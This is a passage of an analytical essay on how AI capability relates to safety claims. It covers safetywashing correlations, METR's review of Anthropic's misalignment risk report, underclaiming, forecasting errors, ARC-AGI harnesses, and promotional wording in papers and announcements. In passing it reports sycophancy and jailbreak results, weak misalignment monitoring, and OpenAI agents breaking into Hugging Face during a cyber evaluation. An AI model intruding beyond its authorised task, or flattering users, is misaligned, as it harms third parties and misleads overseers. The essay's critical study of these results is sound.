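ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

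where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of the differences are 1 and the other is 0, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%.

Ren and colleagues called a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. In the results below, a higher score on the test always means a safer model:

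| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer in blind comparisons | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
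| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were standard tests of alignment, here meaning how well a model's answers match human preferences. People prefer smart assistants, so a company could raise both scores just by training a larger model. Scores on ETHICS, which Hendrycks had helped to create, tracked capability even more closely. But on the last three tests in the table, more capable models tended to behave less safely, so no company could improve those scores by scale alone. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely captured general capability.

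Their clearest example of how this can happen is the Brier score, which researchers use to judge calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a simplified form, where c is the model's confidence and p is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, the score is the average of

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

and lower is better. Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always 99% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but its score is much better, at about 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU. For a measure based only on the first term, the correlation was 20.1%.

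The figures for single benchmarks are imprecise. If all 26 models had scores on both tests, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 90% for MT-Bench and 31% to 81% for Chatbot Arena. The true correlation for Chatbot Arena could therefore be low by the study's own standard. Many of the models were also small and came from the same few families, so they are not independent cases.

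### Correlation and misrepresentation

A high correlation does not show that anyone has misrepresented anything. Newer cars tend to be both faster and safer, and a manufacturer can honestly advertise good crash tests even if the engine has improved too. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better informed, whatever caused the change. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve properties such as truthfulness, but argue that safety researchers should then work on other problems that will persist as models grow.

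Researchers can also separate the two effects by comparing one fixed model with and without a safety method. A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability across 26 models may work well for that comparison. Ren and colleagues answer that people tend to stop following such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. Their best evidence is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one part of it, the context makes the answer to each question clear, and scores have a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ's designers included that part only for comparison with the ambiguous questions that test for bias, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a measure of safety.

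That is one documented case of a misleading claim by one company. To show that safetywashing is common, someone would have to go through release announcements and find claims of improved safety that rest on such benchmarks alone. The 2024 study shows that companies had the opportunity to safetywash, a weaker conclusion than its title might suggest.

### A later test with stronger models

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check on newer models. It contains 400 requests in which people with few options, such as stateless people and migrant workers who cannot leave their employers, ask for help. A language model graded the advice of 15 AI models from 1 to 5 on measures including how safe it would be to follow. No model averaged above 3.1 on safety. Claude Opus 4.8 gave more practicable advice than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.63 against 2.92) but scored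 slightly lower on safety (2.86 against 2.95).

Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that safety does not follow capability, but their scores only partly support this. Across all 15 models, the Spearman correlation between the safety score and the overall score, which leaves out safety, is about 87%. Among the eight models with the best overall scores, it is only about 15%. The weakest models gave by far the most dangerous advice, but beyond a certain level, better models were not reliably safer. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and the overall score measures skill on this benchmark rather than capability in general. Still, the pattern suggests that the strong correlations of 2024 may depend heavily on the very weak models in the sample.

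### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Most safety claims by AI companies get little outside checking. Navaie looked at ten papers on alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or external test of its main claim. This is a very small sample, and Navaie coded the papers alone. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, did carry out an outside check in October 2026, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low.

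METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

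This is the best evidence for the objection because it bears directly on the risk step. If a model is safe mainly because it could not do much harm even if it tried, each capability gain weakens the case that it is safe. Alignment training or safeguards then have to make up the difference, and METR was not convinced that they could, so a finding that the risk is low may not hold for a more capable model. METR's judgment is a best guess about one company's models in July, and it concerns misalignment rather than deliberate misuse.

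### Fewer accidents and better safety research

Defenders of capability gains can reply that incompetence is dangerous too. A model that misreads a prescription can kill someone without any bad intent, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. *HearsayBench*, for example, reports that the score for avoiding physical harm rose from 2.73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 3.48 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

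The total number of accidents also depends on how much work people give the model. If its error rate falls from 2% to 1% while its workload grows from one million tasks to five million, its mistakes rise from 20,000 to 50,000. That may still be an improvement if people would have made more mistakes on the same tasks. The reply is therefore strong for ordinary errors, but it does little to address misuse, since an attacker also benefits from a model that makes fewer mistakes.

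Another reply is that safety research needs capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give two reasons for thinking so, although they oppose a race to build more powerful AI. Findings about weak systems may not carry over to stronger ones, so researchers need strong ones to study. Capable models can also do some of the research, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind plan to use them this way. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries show that a model can already do security work that used to take experts years.

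The reply shows that pausing capability work would have a downside for safety. It doesn't show that each gain reduces risk on balance, because the same gain also gives researchers a more dangerous system to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race would undermine safety research, since it rewards speed over caution. Whether a gain reduces risk depends largely on how much of the new capability goes into safety work, and on whether the results arrive before the next, stronger model.

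In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar argument about computer security in an open letter. A month earlier, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The signatories wrote that AI advances were "already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). They also predicted that AI attacks would become more frequent and complex within months, and called the time available "the defenders' window". Anthropic and OpenAI can use that window better than almost anyone because, unlike a small hospital, they knew about the cryptographic weaknesses first and have the engineers to replace their own encryption by mid-2027.

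## The objection that critics understate what AI can do

Underclaiming, or describing AI systems as less capable than the evidence shows, can do harm even when the writer means to correct hype. For example, a hospital that plans its defenses around last year's AI may prepare for the wrong attacks. Bowman (2021) warned fellow natural language processing researchers of this harm in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. The dispute is again about the measurement step, but here the mistake is inferring too little from the evidence.

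### Old failures cited as current ones

Bowman's main example is a 2017 study in which Jia and Liang tested systems that answered questions about short passages. They used a simple algorithm to add misleading text to the passages. The added text didn't fool people, but the score of the best system they tested fell from 81 out of 100 to 39. By 2019 a newer system, XLNet, scored 69 on the same altered passages, which put it about half as far from a perfect score. Yet Tal Linzen's award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

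Linzen had a point, since XLNet still scored 20 points lower on the altered passages than on the originals. The weakness had shrunk but not disappeared, and readers could not learn this from the citation.

Delays in research make this mistake easy. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analyzing language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in 2018. On one commonsense test, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have analyzed with the same tools, scored 96%. Anyone who reviews such papers will compare new models' successes with old models' failures, and may conclude that the successes are not real. Ten papers is a small sample, but a later check at another conference found a typical delay of two years.

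Some tests make a system look weak by design. If a system answers 95% of questions correctly and the test writers keep only questions it gets wrong, it will score 0% on the finished test. Bowman points out that the same method could make a careful human look weak, because people disagree about many of the answers in language tests. Humanity's Last Exam has this problem to some extent, as its designers said.

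Bowman also discusses Bender and Koller's 2020 argument that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if "meaning" is a relation between language and the world outside it, but adds that the argument can't be used to predict how well the system will translate. Several later papers cited it as if it could.

Others have since tested the related idea that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine superficial patterns in text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models without examples of correct output. The rules went against common patterns in text, so a model that relied on those patterns would tend to get the answers wrong. Over 50 attempts per rule, the models generally moved in the direction the rules required, and some translations matched a complicated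 answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the strong version of the parrot claim is false, though they do not claim that the models understand language as people do.

The models used, such as GPT-4o, were old by 2026, but this hardly weakens the result. Developers try to keep a model's successes and remove its failures in the next model, so an old success is better evidence about current systems than an old failure. Bowman therefore proposes, for failures only, that anyone reporting one should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the current best, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

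### Stronger and more dangerous

Bowman warns that it can backfire when researchers stress a system's weaknesses to discourage its deployment. Suppose an employer uses a language model to sort job applications, and a researcher objects that the model does not understand language. If the employer finds that the model sorts them well, the researcher loses credibility. The employer may then ignore the researcher's accurate warning that the model is biased against women.

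Bowman also worries that people who believe AI is weak have little reason to prepare for stronger systems. The 2021 paper predicted that better language technology would make mass surveillance and misinformation more effective, and it discussed at some length how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

The objection does not assume that capability is good. Someone can consistently believe that AI is both more capable and more dangerous than reported, and correcting the record would then make the outlook worse. The argument about harm is plausible, but Bowman bases it on how people would be likely to react and gives no case of an employer or government that dismissed a warning for this reason.

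### Eighteen months of forecasts

Bowman's examples show that underclaiming happened in research papers, but not how common it was. Forecasts offer indirect evidence about a wider group, because people who underrate current AI will tend to underestimate what future AI can do. But a forecaster can also judge current AI accurately and misjudge how fast it will improve.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with what happened over 18 months. Todd, who writes about AI, reviewed informal predictions from a March 2025 article and formal ones from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that superforecasters are people who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments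 on geopolitics. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
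| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's and still far too low. One reason Todd gives is a habit of thinking in percentage points, when a rise from 2% to 4% may be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Log-odds make this easier to see. For a score p, they are

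L = ln(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 and going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, but going from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 41% in the year after December 2024, an increase of 3.5. Another increase of 3.5 would have brought it to 96% by the end of 2026, which is close to what happened. However, it is easy to find the right scale in hindsight, and a straight line can be drawn through any two points.

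Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve it, by 2040. If the chance were the same in each of the 15 years, it would be about 6% a year, so the experts thought an early solution was possible but unlikely.

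The pattern is convincing, with two reservations. Todd published in October, when several forecasts were still two months from their deadlines. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong before its deadline, but one that is too high can't, so an early review will find more of the low ones. This can't explain a gap of 62 points on FrontierMath, but it may affect the overall tally. The misses are also not independent, because mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue from selling the models all rose with the same faster trend. Five low forecasts may therefore mostly reflect one mistake.

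Results differ in other samples. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people from around the start of 2025, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on a software test (88% against 80.9%), underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%), and expected about half the revenue AI companies went on to earn. So at least one group of enthusiasts predicted most of the scores fairly well.

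AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) instead tracks the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one had come true. The failures included predictions that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code and that it would be smarter than any human. This fits Todd's advice to read a company leader's "six months" as six to 18. Todd calls such forecasts slightly too optimistic, but a business that planned around six months might wait three times as long.

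### ARC-AGI and the software around a model

The ARC-AGI tests show how quickly a reported weakness can go out of date. François Chollet devised them to measure how well a system handles puzzles unlike any it has seen. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

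Smaller teams also made large gains. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning ARC-AGI-2 score in ARC Prize's annual contest, where systems must run offline, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reports reaching 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model and four GPUs.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal as well as the rules. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline. A system gets 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as that baseline, so wasted moves can lower the score even on levels it completes.

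| Date in 2026 | Best OpenAI or other model at the time | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in how much of the model's earlier work they keep. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) reports that in July the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model had access to its past moves and short notes, but not the plan behind them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run that kept the reasoning and condensed the history. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%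 with no change to the model.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both standard and adapted runs for the next model, Astra. The adapted run cost about $19,000 and the standard run about $26,000. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapted setup with Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to none.

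Constantin's title goes too far in the other direction. In the standard setup, the new model scored 62.7% and the old one scored 7.8%, so the model accounts for much of the gain. The adapted score is a fair measure of what Astra and its software can do together. Models are better compared by the standard score, on which Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra with 79%, as Mowshowitz reports.

A result from July supports Bowman more strongly. Zeng and colleagues wrote software that has a model express each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the software scored 95.35% on the public games. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with more reasoning effort and kept the better score, which raises the result somewhat. Even so, anyone who had concluded from the 7.8% figure that July's models couldn't handle such games was badly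 wrong. A skeptic can answer that people supplied the strategy, and that the test is partly meant to measure whether a model can find one itself.

### From correct forecasts to progress

Forecasters who predicted every score exactly would understand how fast scores rise, but not necessarily what the scores measure or whom the gains help. Epoch AI makes this point about a test of AI research skills. The test's tasks give quick, clear feedback, unlike real research with millions of lines of code.

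In mathematics, later results provided some of the missing evidence of construct validity. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and doing original work. But the models then solved hundreds of open problems, so their high scores had reflected more than an ability to do well on the test.

Revenue is more direct evidence of benefit, since people rarely keep paying for something useless. But companies may sell AI below cost, so a buyer may gain less than the cost of providing the service. Revenue also doesn't show how AI affects anyone other than the buyer. Todd notes that, as most forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Someone can therefore be right about how fast AI is advancing and hold almost any view of how much good it has done so far.

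### The complaint about credulous reporting

Some skeptics think the greater problem is that commentators treat advertising as evidence. A company that has spent billions on a model and needs billions more has a strong incentive to choose tests that make the model look good, and failures get less attention than record scores.

The best example comes from security. Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that Claude Mythos turned Firefox bugs into a working attack in 72% of attempts, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test used a copy of the browser without some of its important defenses, and nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that Mozilla has since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos fully succeeded 4.4% of the time. Anthropic disclosed all this, so the complaint is mainly about people who repeated the 72% figure without these details.

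Skeptics have also made mistakes. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the model looked like a genuine advance, though he denied that success on ARC-AGI proves general intelligence. He also complained that outsiders know little about how the system works and that enthusiasts, but not skeptics, got an advance look at it. For Marcus, the key question was how robust the model's new abilities are, and he expected many problems with open-ended work. This position is reasonable and much easier to test than a claim about what AI can never do.

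### Observations that would decide the matter

Researchers could measure how common underclaiming is by randomly sampling papers that report failures and repeating each test on the best model available when the paper came out. If most of the failures disappear, Bowman is right about the field as a whole, not just about a few citations. If most remain, the papers were fair even though they used old models.

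The complaint about credulity should be tested the same way. Outsiders could take a random sample of capability claims from announcements and repeat the tests with new tasks and a single published setup, keeping the model's memory intact. If the gains largely vanish, commentators have been too trusting. Both complaints could be correct, because Bowman's is mostly about research papers and the other is mostly about how people interpret company announcements.

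Answering Marcus's question would require longer trials of ordinary work, with tasks that nobody has turned into a benchmark and people who check the results. When GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, users were already reporting failures, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). A trial could show how often the model fails and whether it fails less often than the one it replaced, which user reports can't. The trial would be especially useful if enthusiasts and skeptics wrote down their predictions first.

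## How research papers and company announcements word their results

Several teams have studied how common promotional wording is by counting such words in abstracts, measuring how often authors write about software as if it were a person, and recording which benchmarks companies show the public.

### Sensational language in abstracts

Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, studied the titles and abstracts of 24,772 NeurIPS conference papers published between 1987 and 2024. They compared these with about 2.8 million papers from the preprint server arXiv and 24.5 million from PubMed, a database of medical research. They also split the arXiv papers by subject to compare machine learning and related fields with others such as physics.

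Sensational language was counted using a word list that Neil Millar and colleagues had drawn up to study medical grant applications. The list groups words under headings such as novelty, scale, importance and rigor. In NeurIPS abstracts, listed words rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, an increase of just over half. Novelty words reached about 2.2 times their 2015 rate, and scale words about 3.0 times.

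The change is small in absolute terms. Computer science abstracts average about 156 words (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025, *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*), so an abstract of that length would have gone from 1.7 listed words to 2.6. Few readers would notice one extra "novel" in a single paper, but across the roughly 4,500 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2024, the increase is a clear change of habit.

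Other fields have changed too. Rangarajan and Krishnan describe a much slower rise in the arXiv papers outside machine learning, which they show on a chart without giving figures. Cunningham and colleagues looked at 17 million journal articles published from 2000 to 2024 and found that sensational language had increased in all 23 fields they examined. Business had the highest rate for most of the period, but computer science has now overtaken it. So AI researchers seem to be following a trend across science, only faster than most. (Computer science is broader than AI, of course, and many AI papers appear at conferences rather than in journals.)

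The topics at NeurIPS have also shifted as the conference has grown. If papers that introduce large datasets use more words about scale than papers that prove theorems, a shift toward dataset papers would raise the average use of those words even if no author changed style. Comparing papers within the same topic would show whether style has changed too.

### AI writing tools as a rival explanation

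The rate of sensational language in NeurIPS abstracts rose faster after late 2022, when ChatGPT and similar tools became widely available. Rangarajan and Krishnan suggest that these tools amplify such language. If so, some of the recent increase may be due more to the software used to edit the abstracts than to what researchers think of their results.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this indirectly. In each article, they counted the 300 words most overrepresented in AI-generated abstracts, such as "delve" and "underscores". In the four fields they examined closely, including computer science, the quarter of recent articles with the most of these words scored about 30% higher on sensational language than the quarter with the fewest.

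Part of that association may exist because "groundbreaking" counts both as one of the top ten AI words and as sensational language. Authors who like to promote their work may also be keener on AI tools. But even if the tools caused the full 30% difference, they couldn't explain the whole rise. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI had modified 17.5% of computer science papers on arXiv in 2024. If the tools raised each of those abstracts' scores by 30%, the average would rise by only about 5%, compared with the 54% increase at NeurIPS. The true effect could be larger, since the quarter with the most AI words surely includes abstracts that people wrote unaided. Still, the increase began years before the tools existed, so they probably accelerated a trend already under way.

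### Why a word list cannot detect exaggeration

Rangarajan and Krishnan write that the listed words capture language that overstates the evidence, but a word count can't establish that. Cunningham and colleagues' examples include "robust", "efficient", "significant", "diverse" and "first". In machine learning, a robust method is one that still works when its inputs change, and an efficient one uses little computation. A program that only matches words would also count "first" in "we first train the model".

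Some praise is accurate. AI systems improved enormously between 2015 and 2024, and a paper that reports a large gain may be right to call it significant. These gains are a weaker explanation for the doubling in the rate of novelty words, because conferences have always expected papers to contain something new. A more likely reason is that reviewers have far more papers to read than they used to, and researchers compete for their attention.

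The list also misses exaggeration that uses ordinary words. When Rangarajan and Krishnan ran their software on their own abstract, it scored zero for sensational language, although the abstract opens by stating that machine learning research "has grown exponentially". That claim may be true, but the software could not check it.

The counts are good evidence that abstracts have become more promotional, but weak evidence that they have become less accurate, because nobody compared the words with the results they describe.

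### AnthroScore

Authors can also make a system sound impressive by describing it as if it had a mind. *ANTHROSCORE* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measures such anthropomorphic language without a word list. It relies on English speakers usually calling a person "he" or "she" and a machine "it".

For each sentence that mentions a system, the software replaces the mention with a blank. It then uses RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to estimate how likely each pronoun is to fill that blank. The score is

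A = ln(P_human / P_non-human)

where P_human is the total probability of "he", "she", "him" and "her", and P_non-human is the total probability of "it" and "its".

One of the paper's examples is "The machine learning model will start to become aware of the visual world", which becomes "____ will start to become aware of the visual world" when the system is removed. If RoBERTa gave human pronouns a total probability of 30% in the blank and non-human ones 10% (made-up numbers), the score would be ln(0.30/0.10), or about 1.1, which means that the sentence frames the model as human with odds of three to one. A score of zero means even odds. In a random sample of sentences, the average was −3.28, or odds of about 27 to 1 in favor of "it", so most technical writing still treats software as a thing.

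Cheng and colleagues applied this measure to about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, and to 55,000 from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. The average score rose in both collections, and the rank correlations between year and score were 0.54 and 0.63. Papers about language models scored higher than others, and news headlines about the research scored higher than the abstracts. Among the ten largest arXiv categories, however, only machine learning showed a clear rise, so the overall trend partly reflects the growing share of machine learning papers.

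An update by Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, uses a simpler measure, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence that scores above zero:

| Abstracts | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology, 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |
| Computer science on arXiv, January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Those that mention large language models, same period | Over 40% | 48% |

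The rows cover different collections of papers, so joining them into one curve that rises from 11% to 34% would be a mistake. The measure also rises with the number of sentences about a model in each abstract. If each such sentence has a 10% chance of scoring above zero, an abstract with four of them has a 34% chance of containing at least one that does, and an abstract with five has a 41% chance. One more sentence about the model per abstract could produce the whole rise on arXiv. The original score doesn't have this problem because it averages over sentences, so its upward trend is better evidence.

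### Human-like wording is not always praise

To check the method, two of the researchers labeled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. On the 300 sentences they had chosen at random, their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.40 at first. It rose to 0.87 after they discussed their disagreements and labeled the sentences again. The sentences they judged anthropomorphic tended to have higher scores, but the first round suggests that even specialists don't always agree on what counts as anthropomorphic.

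The researchers did not label sentences anthropomorphic for saying that a model "learns" patterns from data, because they decided that such a model is just doing what its designers built it to do. AnthroScore often gives these sentences high scores anyway. This disagreement matters a good deal because "learn" is so common in machine learning papers.

A sentence can also have a high AnthroScore without claiming progress. One high-scoring example is a news article's statement that large language models "don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes". Verbs such as "struggle", "suffer" and "fail", which describe weaknesses in human terms, are typical of high-scoring sentences in the ACL papers. The rise in AnthroScore is therefore evidence that researchers increasingly write about models as if they were people, but only indirect evidence that they praise models more.

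Cheng and colleagues found that "understand" occurs 1.7 times as often in papers about language models as in other papers, which lends some support to McDermott's old complaint about hopeful names. But Ibrahim and Cheng acknowledge that thinking of models in human terms helped researchers discover useful techniques, such as prompting a model to work through a problem step by step. They want researchers to consider other ways of thinking as well, rather than ban this one.

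### What companies chose to show in 2025

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and company blogs now largely define the state of the art. They recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 organizations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI, and four Chinese developers (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai).

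Of the 139 releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231 different ones. Most of these benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) appeared in only one organization's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. A reader comparing two companies' models from their announcements would often have found few benchmarks in common.

The 63.2% figure somewhat overstates the problem because it counts an obscure benchmark as heavily as a famous one. The announcements analyzed did share a small core of benchmarks, though use fell quickly beyond the most popular ones. The math competition AIME 2025 was mentioned most often, appearing in 46.8% of announcements, while the tenth most frequent benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

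Baack and colleagues ranked benchmarks by popularity, which they measured by multiplying the number of organizations by the number of releases and taking the square root. A benchmark in 16 releases from four companies would score 8, while one in 16 releases from a single company would score 4. This keeps companies that release many models from dominating the ranking. AIME 2025 came first, followed by GPQA Diamond (science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

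Across the whole collection of benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. Among the 2025 benchmarks that Western organizations highlighted, the industry share was 64.5%. In 36 cases, a company reported its own model's score on a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own benchmarks.

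A company that writes its own test can choose tasks that suit its model, and it will usually know the test better than its competitors. But it may also know customers' needs better than academics do, and it can pay experts to write the questions. When a company writes a benchmark, readers have a reason to look more closely at how it works. Cognition's FrontierCode is one such benchmark, and the company's own model did badly on it.

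### LiveCodeBench under several names

Baack and colleagues compared what each benchmark's designers said it measured with how companies labeled it. In their clearest example, LiveCodeBench, the designers said they built the benchmark to test coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test.

DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. DeepSeek and Z.ai also used it as evidence of skill at agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Alibaba's labels included "text" and "post-training".

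Not all of these are misleading. Programming does involve reasoning, and "post-training" is a stage of a model's development, so Alibaba may have used it to describe the models in a table rather than the skill tested. "Cost-efficient Intelligence" is harder to defend because it presents a score on programming problems as evidence of general intelligence and adds a claim about price that the problems can't test. The same result can therefore be used to support a narrow claim in one announcement and a very broad one in another, even though the broad claim requires a much larger inference from the score and comes with no new evidence.

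### Which knowledge counts as general

"General knowledge application" was the second most popular category of benchmark, and 74.5% of the release announcements highlighted at least one of its top five tests. Adding up the subjects that Baack and colleagues list for each test gives a rough idea of how general they are:

| Test | What its designers set out to do | Questions on science, technology, engineering or math |
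|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Support research on supervising AI | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Test knowledge at the frontier of research | 82% |
| MMMU | Test college-level problems that include images | 49% |
| MMLU-Pro | Make MMLU harder and more dependent on reasoning | 48% |
| MMLU | Test knowledge across many subjects | 33% |

These totals exclude medicine, except in Humanity's Last Exam, where it shares a category with biology. Baack and colleagues conclude that all five tests focus heavily on science and technology. This is clearly true of GPQA Diamond, which is 90% chemistry and physics, and of Humanity's Last Exam, which is 41% math. It is less convincing for MMLU, where two thirds of the questions are about other subjects. Art and design account for only 3.1% of the questions in the five tests combined.

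Benchmark papers also distinguish knowledge from reasoning without defining the difference. MMLU-Pro gives each question six more wrong options and adds more college-level problems, described as requiring "deliberate reasoning". GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam were designed to contain questions that nobody could answer with a quick search. But an answer can be hard to find and still take no reasoning. Someone who has read the right anatomy paper can say how many tendons a hummingbird's tail bone supports without working anything out.

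Baack and colleagues trace some of this vagueness to an interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI). The MMMU and MMLU-Pro papers say the benchmarks are meant to track progress toward "Expert AGI", which an earlier framework defines as matching the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. The framework doesn't specify which adults or how many tasks. A company that reports a higher MMMU score can therefore seem to be reporting progress toward AGI, even if its announcement never uses the term.

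### GPQA as a test for supervisors

GPQA began as a tool for studying scalable oversight, the safety problem of how people can tell good answers from bad ones if AI systems come to know more than they do. Researchers studying this problem need questions that have known answers but that a supervisor can't answer alone.

GPQA collects questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts could answer and other people could not, even with the internet. In an experiment, a non-expert might see a model's answer, question the model about it, and then decide whether to accept it. The researchers have the answer key, so they can test whether this procedure leads the non-expert to the correct answer.

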